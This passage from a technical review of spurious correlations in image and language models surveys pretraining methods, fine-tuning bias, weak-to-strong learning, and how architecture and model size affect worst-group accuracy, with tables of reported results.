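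| Core feature to decode | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in paired images | 51.5 | 86.1 | 79.9 |
| Shape of colored shapes | 44.0 | 82.7 | 52.5 |
| Tumor, original Camelyon17 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Tumor, perfect correlation | 73.4 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| Land use, original FMOW | 35.6 | 29.6 | 22.8 |
| Land use, perfect correlation | 25.7 | 26.9 | 18.3 |

On the paired images, the supervised network did barely better than guessing, while the self-supervised networks had learned a good object feature without labels. With a last layer fitted to the biased data, all three types of network scored about 51% on the object, so their predictions alone would not have shown this difference.

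The advantage of self-supervised training depends on an extreme correlation. Supervised training was 6 points ahead on the original FMOW and fell behind, by about 1 point, only when the correlation was perfect. On the colored shapes, the two methods did about equally well at correlation coefficients of 0 and 0.5, and the gap appeared at 1. A correlation strength of 95% with two equally common classes corresponds to a coefficient of 0.9, which Shi and colleagues did not test. Some of the losses on Camelyon17 and FMOW may also come from having fewer training images, because some were discarded to create the perfect correlation.

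The self-supervised methods also differed. On the colored shapes, BYOL reached 91.1%, SimCLR 87.8% and SimSiam 69.2%, so training without labels does not guarantee a good core feature. Autoencoders kept information about the object in the paired images but did poorly on shapes and satellite images. Shi and colleagues suggest that reconstruction uses much of a network's capacity on fine detail.

### What the networks rely on

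The training method can also affect how much a network relies on the core feature. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared three ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, ViT-B/16. One was trained with supervision, one with DINO, and one with a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

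A ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 square patches. Kang and colleagues removed one patch at a time and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct class fell. They then used the rectangle that human annotators had drawn around the object to compute

reliance ratio = largest fall from a patch outside the rectangle / largest fall from a patch inside it.

A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the object's rectangle. For the 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for supervised training and 0.68 for MAE. The pattern was similar when Kang and colleagues compared average falls instead of the largest ones. On images that at least one network got wrong, the ratios were much closer together, at 0.83 for DINO, 0.94 for supervised training and 0.84 for MAE.

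These ratios measure how much a network uses a feature, not how well the feature can be decoded. The rectangles only approximate the boundary of the core feature, because they usually include some background and annotators sometimes missed part of the object. Replacing rectangles with exact outlines, which were available for 12,419 images, changed most scores by less than 0.05.

The result for MAE suggests that self-supervised training does not in general reduce reliance on spurious features. *Corner Cases* (2025), which varies the size and position of objects against misleading backgrounds, found similar weaknesses in an MAE-trained network and in the others it tested. In one of the four groups, the MAE-trained network had the lowest accuracy of all the networks compared.

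### CLIP, DINOv2 and later models

Many current vision systems build on CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network to give a photo and its caption similar vectors. In Yang and colleagues' 2023 comparison, two versions of CLIP had decoded core accuracies of 75.5% and 78.2% on Waterbirds after fine-tuning, while a vision transformer pretrained with DINO reached 90.2%. Poorer initial features, damage during fine-tuning, or both could explain this gap.

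CLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning, by comparing an image's vector with those of written descriptions such as "a photo of a sports car". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models this way, including recent ones such as SigLIP 2. Models pretrained on more images tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars.

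Sarridis and colleagues also emphasize data quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset of about 2 billion images, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute this gap to filtering alone, but their other results make that doubtful. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered set led on CelebA, 81.1% to 52.7%. The models trained on each dataset also differ in architecture. These scores, too, measure how well the models use core features, not how well those features can be decoded from their representations.

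The way an answer is read out of CLIP affects how reliable it is. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether CLIP could tell real members of a class from images that contain only something associated with the class. Comparing the images with written descriptions was more reliable than using linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. The image vectors evidently contained information about the class that the linear classifiers did not use well.

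*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares frozen networks from several families. It fits a linear classifier to one synthetic image per class, and together these images are made to stand in for the whole biased training set. Spawrious contains pictures of four dog breeds, with backgrounds that change between training and testing.

| Frozen network | Spawrious | Waterbirds |
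|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| CLIP | 43.1 | 77.9 |
| EVA-02 | 36.5 | 78.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | 32.7 | 77.8 |

DINOv2, a larger-scale successor to DINO, scores far higher than the other models on Spawrious. The Waterbirds column is much less informative than it looks, because 4,510 of the 5,794 test images show landbirds. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 77.8%, and the classifiers for CLIP, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 may have done little more than give that answer.

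More training images did not solve the problem on Spawrious. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) reports an average score of only 53.6% for classifiers trained on the full training set. That set contains the misleading backgrounds, so the low score may reflect the classifiers rather than the features.

Researchers have mostly given the newest models broader tests. Linear classifiers on *DINOv3* (2025) beat those on DINOv2 by 13 points on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. ObjectNet changes many things at once, so the improvement can't be traced to spurious features in particular. The most useful measurement from 2022 was decoding from balanced groups before and after fine-tuning, and none of these studies repeats it on a current model.

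### Spurious correlations in the pretraining data

Pretraining data has its own spurious correlations, including some that people cannot see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. For example, photos of football tend to come from lenses with longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land, so traces of the lens can help predict the subject.

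To test the effect on learning, they trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on altered versions of ImageNet. They assigned each category one of 22 JPEG compression settings and varied the probability that an image received its category's setting instead of a random one. They then froze each network and classified normal test images by finding the training images with the most similar representations. Weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, but strong ones clearly reduced it. When the test images had the same link between category and compression, accuracy rose instead, so the networks had partly replaced features of the objects with traces of the compression.

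Compression and category are naturally only weakly correlated in ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, Stojnić and colleagues measured 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, well within the range where they saw no noticeable loss. Camera settings may matter more in captioned web images. Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million such images, with correlations of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 between camera settings and topic, and trained a ResNet-50 on each with CLIP's method. The 0.255 set was a random sample, so it reflects the natural level. The weaker the correlation in the training set, the better the network recognized objects. However, the selection also changed the mix of topics in each set, which could account for part of the difference.

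## Biased fine-tuning data: what pretraining does not repair

Pretraining can give a network a good core feature, but the network may still rely on a spurious feature that predicts the label in the fine-tuning data. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) concluded that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

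### New inputs and new frequencies

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways test data can differ from training data. In an out-of-support shift, the test data includes inputs that could not plausibly have appeared in training, such as night photos when all the training photos show daytime. An in-support shift changes only how often familiar combinations occur. Suppose 90% of cats in the training photos are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors, and the test photos reverse these proportions. A network that relies on the setting will then make many more errors.

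Waterbirds is an in-support shift because its training set contains some waterbirds on land. If the correlation strength were 100%, the training set would contain none, and test images of waterbirds on land would be out of support. The boundary is gradual, since a combination that makes up 1% of the training data is almost new to the model.

### The initialization theorem

Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove that the distinction matters for a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. The theorem has two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace, meaning that they do not vary at all in at least one direction. The loss must also have a minimum, which rules out data that the classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights would then always reduce the loss further. With a suitable step size, training ends at

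final weights = part that depends only on the training data + part of the initial weights orthogonal to the training inputs.

As in Zhai and colleagues' proof about reweighting, each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to the subspace those inputs span. Within the subspace, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. The orthogonal part adds nothing to the score of an input inside the subspace, so pretraining can affect predictions only for inputs outside the subspace.

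The toy classifier from the first section, score = a × c + b × s, illustrates this in two dimensions. Suppose that the classes are equally common, the bird feature c has the right sign in 90% of training examples, the background feature s has it in 95%, and their errors are independent. All four combinations of signs then occur. The inputs span the whole plane, which leaves no orthogonal part, and training always ends at

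a = ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.2
b = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9.

The final classifier follows the background whenever the two features disagree. It would be the same even if pretraining had set a to 10 and b to 0.

Now suppose that c and s always agree in the training data and match the label 90% of the time. Every input lies on the line c = s, so each update changes a and b by the same amount. Training brings a + b to 2.2 but leaves a − b at its initial value. The last two columns show the scores for a waterbird, where a positive score is correct.

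| Initial a, b | Final a, b | On water (c = 1, s = 1) | On land (c = 1, s = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2.1, 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0, 2 | 0.1, 2.1 | 2.2 | −2.0 |

The three classifiers make the same prediction on the familiar input but not on the new one. Pretraining can therefore help or harm when the correlation is perfect.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, which also learn their features and can often fit the training data perfectly. The evidence for these networks has to come from experiments.

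### Effective robustness on ImageNet

Pretrained networks are often more accurate on all kinds of data, so a higher score on shifted data does not show that they cope better with the shift itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use effective robustness, which compares a network with others of the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They first fit a line to the accuracies of networks trained from scratch:

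predicted shifted accuracy = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + intercept)
effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used to rescale the accuracies so that their relationship is closer to a straight line. If networks trained from scratch that score 80% on ordinary data typically score 65% on the shifted data, a pretrained network that scores 80% on ordinary data and 70% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 5 points.

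The line was fitted to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared with 55 models that had been pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion image-text pairs. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet categories. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photos that closely resembles the original, none had effective robustness above 1.80 points.

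Results on ImageNet-V2 reveal little about spurious features in particular, because its photos may simply be harder than ImageNet's. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also divided the shifted datasets into images that look like ImageNet photos and those that do not. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar images, even after an adjustment for difficulty. However, only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as familiar, a small sample for one side of the comparison.

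### The tint, class-frequency and flip tests

The most controlled evidence comes from altered versions of ImageNet. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, CLIP and AugReg, and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch.

| Test | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a color tint specific to their class, half a random tint | random tint | close to zero |
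| Class frequency | 500 classes supply 80% of images, the other 500 supply 20% | shares reversed | close to zero |
| New tint | no tint | random tint | substantial |
| Flip | upright | upside down | substantial |

Only the first test involves a spurious feature. Fitting the last layer before fine-tuning the whole network, which is meant to protect pretrained features, did not help in either of the first two tests. Initializing CLIP's classifier from the written class names did not help either. With that initialization, a low learning rate or very short training preserved some robustness to the spurious tint but generally lowered accuracy on both kinds of test data.

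The result also held at most other strengths of the tint correlation, but when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, pretraining gave some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pretrained networks generalized better from the few available. They connect this to a 2020 finding by Tu and colleagues that pretrained language models learn more from a small number of counterexamples to a spurious correlation. The rule of thumb is therefore least certain for datasets like Waterbirds, which has a correlation strength of 95% and is the kind this field studies most.

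### 64 edited photos against all of CelebA

If pretraining already handles new kinds of input, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, as long as it is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the CelebA hair-color task. They edited photos of women, changing blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond. The new dataset paired each original with its edited copy, so age, hairstyle and other attributes could not predict the label.

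A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness in the worst group. The same model fine-tuned on 64 photos from the new dataset had high accuracy and high effective robustness, although it saw no men during fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch on the edited photos were also robust for their accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even with many more examples.

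Before fine-tuning on the 64 photos, CLIP was already a hair-color classifier based on the words "blond" and "non-blond", so fine-tuning adjusted that classifier rather than teaching the core feature from nothing. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging over 32 datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 photos, which someone with only 64 photos could not do. A simpler dataset with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women also worked, though less well than the edited pairs.

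### Why these results do not contradict the decoding results

In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, pretraining greatly improved how well a decoder could recover the core feature after fine-tuning on biased data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead mostly measured the predictions of a fully fine-tuned network, using the last layer it learned from the biased data. That layer can underweight even a good core feature.

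Effective robustness also leaves out part of the benefit of pretraining. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment on Waterbirds, pretraining greatly raised both worst-group and average accuracy. Effective robustness would count only the worst-group accuracy beyond what a network trained from scratch would reach at the same average accuracy, so it can be zero even when pretraining has improved accuracy on every group.

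Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied CLIP pretraining and last-layer retraining to the FMOW satellite images, separately and together. Each method alone gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and the combination gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected different images, and the combination corrected most of both sets. One would expect this if pretraining supplies better features and retraining weights them better. The separation between the methods was less clean on small photos with a spurious tint and an unfamiliar black border, where every test image had both problems.

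In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. They found that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with others, which is a reason not to separate the two kinds of failure too sharply.

The experiments still support the narrower claim that pretraining does not stop a fully fine-tuned network from relying on a spurious feature when the correlation is moderate. They do not show that pretraining fails to improve the core feature, and the 90% tint test suggests that pretraining can sometimes reduce reliance on a strong spurious feature.

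### Biases that come from pretraining

Pretraining can also introduce a spurious feature. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to classify the gender of people in CelebA and then fine-tuned it to detect other attributes, such as earrings. For comparison, they used three networks pretrained to detect hats, bangs or chubby faces. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the network labels as having it.

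With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender-trained network was more biased than all three comparison networks on 4 of 11 attributes. This extra bias was larger when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and harder to learn than gender. It disappeared after about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A plausible explanation is that the network relies more on its pretrained gender feature until it has enough data to learn the attribute itself.

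Small changes in the fine-tuning data also reduced the bias. The next results are for a network pretrained with MoCo, a self-supervised method, and fine-tuned on 1,024 images to detect bags under the eyes. In the test set, women make up 20% of the people with this attribute. AUC measures overall performance, as in the X-ray experiments.

| Share of women among fine-tuning images with the attribute | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
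|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Reweighting existing images instead of collecting new ones had a smaller effect, with a gap of −0.17 at 40%. All of these networks were ResNet-50s with every layer fine-tuned. Only their predictions were measured, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning removed the gender feature from the representation or only reduced its weight.

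Fine-tuning cannot correct a pretrained bias that its data never contradicts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues (2022), in which a network pretrained on ImageNet stayed highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos with no tennis-ball class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that one component of an ImageNet-pretrained network responded to text annotations in the corners of chest X-rays on 123 images, or 61.5% of those tested. After full fine-tuning, it still responded to the annotations on 121 of those 123 images, and on 62.5% of all images tested. The annotations were correlated with disease in the training data, so the fine-tuning data did not discourage the response.

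Other recent results are weaker or point the other way. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) finds that ImageNet pretraining passes on some dependence on where objects appear in an image, but networks trained from scratch depend on position slightly more. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built image-and-language systems from ten CLIP models and compared social biases before and after training. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, but with only ten models even a correlation of 0.61, the strongest they found, missed the usual threshold, so the study could easily have overlooked a moderate effect. Unlike Wang and Russakovsky, they also froze CLIP and the language model and trained only the connection between them.

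### Biased data and current language models

Large language models undergo far more pretraining than these image networks, but biased fine-tuning data can still affect them. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples had an artificial bias. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, but on mathematics problems it stayed similar or rose slightly. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust, though the evidence was inconclusive. The study did not train models from scratch or run decoding tests, so it cannot isolate the effect of pretraining or show whether the failure lies in the representation.

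*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes GRASP, a method that identifies a suspected spurious factor without labels and removes the part of each update that would make the model rely on it more. The factor stays in the representation, where the model may need it for legitimate purposes.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Spurious correlations can also reach a pretrained network through another model's labels. In weak-to-strong learning, a weaker teacher model trains on a small labeled dataset and then labels a larger one for a stronger student model. The student is often more accurate than the teacher. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyzed the conditions under which the student still outperforms the teacher when minority groups are rare.

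They study linear regression on fixed pretrained features, and assume that both models represent the core feature fully. The teacher mixes it more heavily with information about the group. In the simplest case, the student has plenty of data and represents the groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's. The errors are then proportional to

teacher: p + (test share − teacher share)² × D
student: 1 + (student share − teacher share)² × D.

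Each share is the proportion of minority examples in the test data, the teacher's training data or the student's training data. D measures how clearly the teacher's features separate the groups, and p, which is at least 2, grows with the number of dimensions the teacher uses for group information. If the teacher's and student's shares are equal, the student always does better than the teacher. If the teacher's share is 40%, the student's is 10% and the test share is 50%, the teacher's error is p + 0.01D and the student's is 1 + 0.09D. The student then does worse than the teacher once D exceeds 12.5 × (p − 1), even with more unlabeled data.

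Liu and colleagues then tested classifiers on Waterbirds and three other image datasets, using pairs of pretrained networks that included CLIP and DINOv2. Adding minority examples to the student's data increased the student's advantage when the teacher had learned from balanced groups, but reduced it when the teacher had learned from the original imbalanced data. A plausible reason is that a biased teacher mislabels many minority examples, so including more of them gives the student more wrong labels. Balancing the groups therefore helps much less when the labels depend on the spurious feature.

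Retraining the student on the examples it classified most confidently, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by a relative 21%. The feature extractors were frozen, so these gains came entirely from better last layers.

Weak-to-strong learning can also fail on new kinds of input, even though pretraining usually helps with those. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on normal ImageNet photos and had it label corrupted ones, such as photos with altered brightness or contrast. For 11 of 19 types of corruption, the student trained on those labels did worse than the teacher.

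## Architecture and model size

Most of the experiments so far keep the network fixed, usually a ResNet-50 or BERT, and vary the training method or the starting weights. Izmailov and colleagues also varied the network. They trained 78 image networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMOW and 40 on the chest X-rays, and measured the decoded core accuracy of each.

### Ordinary accuracy and decoded core accuracy

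The survey included two main kinds of network. Convolutional networks, such as VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt, apply small filters to neighboring pixels and combine the results over many layers. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all the patches within a single layer. The networks ranged from the small ResNet-18 to the very large ViT-Huge, and most had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-22k, with or without labels. Izmailov and colleagues then trained every network in the ordinary way, with the same settings for each dataset, except that they reweighted the classes on the X-rays.

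On Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, decoded core accuracy rose roughly linearly with average test accuracy, and the networks with the highest average test accuracy also had the highest decoded core accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy before retraining followed average accuracy less closely. On Waterbirds, many networks scored around 20% in the worst group, with little relation to their average accuracy. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy before retraining was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with an average of 95.45%. The largest ConvNeXt had a higher average, 96.2%, but lower worst-group accuracy. Some networks evidently give the core feature more weight even though they represent it no better.

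One reason for the straight line may be that the spurious feature can give a network only limited accuracy. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on Waterbirds, so further gains have to come from information about the bird. The X-rays do not fit the pattern, and retraining often failed to improve the networks trained on them.

The relationship is useful because measuring ordinary accuracy requires no group labels. But it does not show which property of a network improves the core feature, since the networks differ in architecture, size and pretraining at once. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the shared settings worked badly for some of the vision transformers. Poorly trained networks score low on both measures, so including them could make the relationship look stronger than it is among well-trained networks.

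The table compares the best decoded accuracies in the survey with those of the usual ResNet-50 after ordinary training.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Best network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1 | 97.2 (ConvNeXt Large) | 6.1 |
| CelebA | 89.4 | 92.2 (ConvNeXt Large) | 2.8 |
| FMOW | 41.6 | 50.6 (ConvNeXt Small) | 9.0 |

Replacing the network therefore helped more than replacing ordinary training with group DRO, which changed decoded accuracy by less than 2 points on these datasets. The two ConvNeXt Large results come from a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k, so pretraining accounts for an unknown part of the difference. On FMOW, Izmailov and colleagues tested only the smaller ConvNeXts to save computing time. The best result on the public FMOW leaderboard at the time was 47.6%, although most methods there, unlike last-layer retraining, do not train on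 the validation data.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, concluded that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks if they are pretrained on enough data. They compared transformers with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, after ordinary training on Waterbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, without last-layer retraining. ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k.

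| Network | Parameters (millions) | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 | 41.8 | 71.7 |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 | 46.7 | 85.5 |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 | 44.6 | 89.3 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT-R50x3 | 211 | 60.3 | 80.5 |

With the larger pretraining set, the base transformer beats the largest BiT by 8.8 points despite having fewer than half as many parameters. With the smaller set, every transformer does worse than every BiT. The small transformer and the smallest BiT have nearly the same number of parameters, but the transformer is 10.4 points ahead with the larger set and 16.8 points behind with the smaller one. The results depend on the combination of architecture and pretraining, so they do not support a general advantage for either family.

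The effect of model size depends on pretraining in the same way. In both families, worst-group accuracy rises steadily with size after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but not after pretraining on ImageNet-1k.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested how much the predictions depend on the background. They pasted each bird onto a water background and a land background, and measured how often a network that classified one version correctly gave the same answer for the other. The base transformer did so for 93.9% of pairs and the largest BiT for 92.9%, a much smaller gap than in worst-group accuracy. The number of pairs, 11,788, equals the total number of images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets, so the test seems to include birds from the training set, which could hide differences on new birds.

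Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' success to better generalization from the few training examples that contradict the spurious correlation. Even the transformers made many errors when such examples were scarce. Their robustness fell sharply when the researchers restricted attention to nearby patches, which suggests that attention across the whole image helps make them robust.

In the survey by Izmailov and colleagues, ConvNeXt Large is a counterexample to the claim about architecture. It is a convolutional network, and it reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before retraining. The transformer reached 89.3%, but its accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs, so the difference is negligible. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because the ConvNeXt is larger and had an extra round of pretraining. After retraining, the ConvNeXt reached 97.2%, so its original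 last layer still underweighted the core feature.

In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) ran a more closely matched comparison of eight networks. All had 20 to 30 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, and they searched the same range of training settings for each. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over 16 runs.

| Convolutional network | Accuracy | Transformer | Accuracy |
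|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.4 | Hiera-T | 43.6 |
| BiT-S | 42.4 | ViT-S | 43.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.7 | DeiT3-S | 51.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | 51.9 | Swin-T | 52.1 |

The best network of each kind scores about 52%, and the 0.2-point difference between them is far smaller than the variation between runs. Scores differ much more among networks of the same kind. ViT-S and DeiT3-S have the same architecture, but their scores differ by 7.8 points. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' description of the networks, this gap comes mainly from the pretraining procedure. They report similar results on CelebA.

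These scores are low for Waterbirds, probably because the study's privacy attack requires networks trained on random halves of the data, which would leave only about 28 waterbirds on land in each half. The ranking may therefore reflect how well each network learns from very few counterexamples, and might change on the full training set.

Izmailov and colleagues decoded the core feature from transformers and convolutional networks and saw no qualitative difference between them. A small difference could still exist, because they used the same settings for every network and poor tuning held back some of the transformers. Zhang and colleagues matched size and tuning but did not decode the core feature.

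### Larger networks under group reweighting

Larger networks usually have better average accuracy, but they can do worse on minority groups. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found this in networks trained with group reweighting. A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example.

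On CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks and increased the width (the number of units per layer) from 1 to 96 times a minimal value. On Waterbirds, they froze a pretrained ResNet-18, applied between 1 and 10,000 random projections to its features, and fitted a linear classifier to the results. They also ran a simulation with artificial features. The table shows their reported worst-group errors converted to accuracies.

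| Data | Best small model | Large models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | at most 57.6% |
| Simulation | 71.5% | about 45% |

The best small models made errors even on the training data. In the worst training group, the error was 12.4% for the smallest CelebA network and 17.7% for the best Waterbirds model, which used 90 projections. The large models classified every training example correctly but failed on new examples from the minority groups.

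Without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so small models have no general advantage. Reweighting helps them because they cannot fit all the training data, and the weights determine which examples they get wrong. Once a network fits all the training data, the weights lose most of their influence.

### The memorization argument

A network can fit all the training data by using the core feature and memorizing the examples where that feature is misleading or too noisy, or by using the spurious feature and memorizing the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favors the solution that requires less memorization.

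Their simulation makes it possible to count the examples. It has 3,000 training examples, 2,700 in majority groups and 300 in minority groups. Each example contains 100 core numbers and 100 spurious numbers:

core number = label + noise with variance 100
spurious number = spurious feature + noise with variance 1,

where the label and the spurious feature are each +1 or −1. Averaging the 100 core numbers reduces the noise variance to 1. The average then has the wrong sign whenever the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens for 16% of examples. Averaging the spurious numbers gives the spurious feature almost without error, but this feature contradicts the label in every minority example. Fitting all the data would therefore require memorizing

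- about 480 examples with the core numbers alone
- 300 examples with the spurious numbers alone.

A large model can memorize either set. Memorizing an example requires additional weight on details specific to that example, and training tends toward solutions with small weights, so it favors the spurious numbers, which require less weight overall. A small model cannot memorize 300 examples, and reweighting gives those examples half of the total loss, so the model has to use the core numbers.

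Sagawa and colleagues changed the simulation to test this explanation. When they replaced the spurious numbers with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse. When they made the groups equal in size, larger models did better than small ones. A model using only the spurious numbers would then misclassify 1,500 examples, so relying on them would no longer reduce how much it had to memorize. Larger models did worse only when the majority groups were large enough and the spurious numbers were at least as informative as the core numbers.

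The argument also suggests removing majority examples until the groups are equal in size, instead of reweighting. A model of any size then gains no advantage from using the spurious feature. Large models trained on balanced groups, with less than 5% of the data, performed about as well as small models trained on all of it, both on average and in the worst group. In CelebA, balancing the groups leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 training images.

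### A failure of the linear layer

These results concern predictions and do not imply that larger networks learn a worse core feature. The Waterbirds experiment cannot test this because the ResNet-18 was frozen. Models of all sizes started from the same features, and the larger ones received more projections of them. The larger models' poor accuracy must therefore come mainly from how the linear layer combined those projections.

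Holstege and colleagues studied the same problem with a simpler simulation. Each of the 1,000 training examples has one core feature, one spurious feature and a number of noise features that they varied. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples and is five times as large as the core feature. With few noise features, the classifier cannot memorize the roughly 100 minority examples, in which the spurious feature contradicts the label. As the number of noise features grows, ordinary logistic regression relies on the spurious feature and uses the noise to fit the minority examples.

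They then whitened the inputs, which removes the advantage of the larger feature. Worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples, and it stayed well above that of ordinary logistic regression beyond that point. For the case with more noise features than examples, they proved that the classifier's dependence on the two features approaches

core influence = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)
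spurious influence = ρ × σ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

Here σ² is the noise variance of each feature before the spurious one is enlarged, ρ is 1 less than twice the correlation strength, and influence is a feature's weight multiplied by its scale. The simulation uses σ² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8, which give a core influence of about 0.97 and a spurious influence of about 0.02. The proof applies when the core and spurious features have equal noise, as the numbers of examples and noise features grow together.

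Whitening adds no information about the label, so in this simulation the core feature was available at every size, but the linear layer used it badly. Whitening can also cause errors when the number of noise features is close to the number of examples, because it greatly enlarges some of the noise. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances.

### Model size under ordinary training

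Group reweighting requires group labels, which are often unavailable. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, therefore tested whether increasing model size also hurts worst-group performance under ordinary training. They varied the depth and width of ResNet and BERT, the depth of VGG, and the width of MobileNet, a compact image network. They trained each network until it fitted nearly all the training data, and averaged the errors over the last ten epochs to reduce noise.

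Larger networks did not do worse in the worst group in any of these experiments. The benefit depended on the starting weights and the dataset:

- With pretrained weights, larger networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%.
- On two CelebA tasks, size made little difference even with pretraining.
- With random weights, larger networks did no better and no worse.

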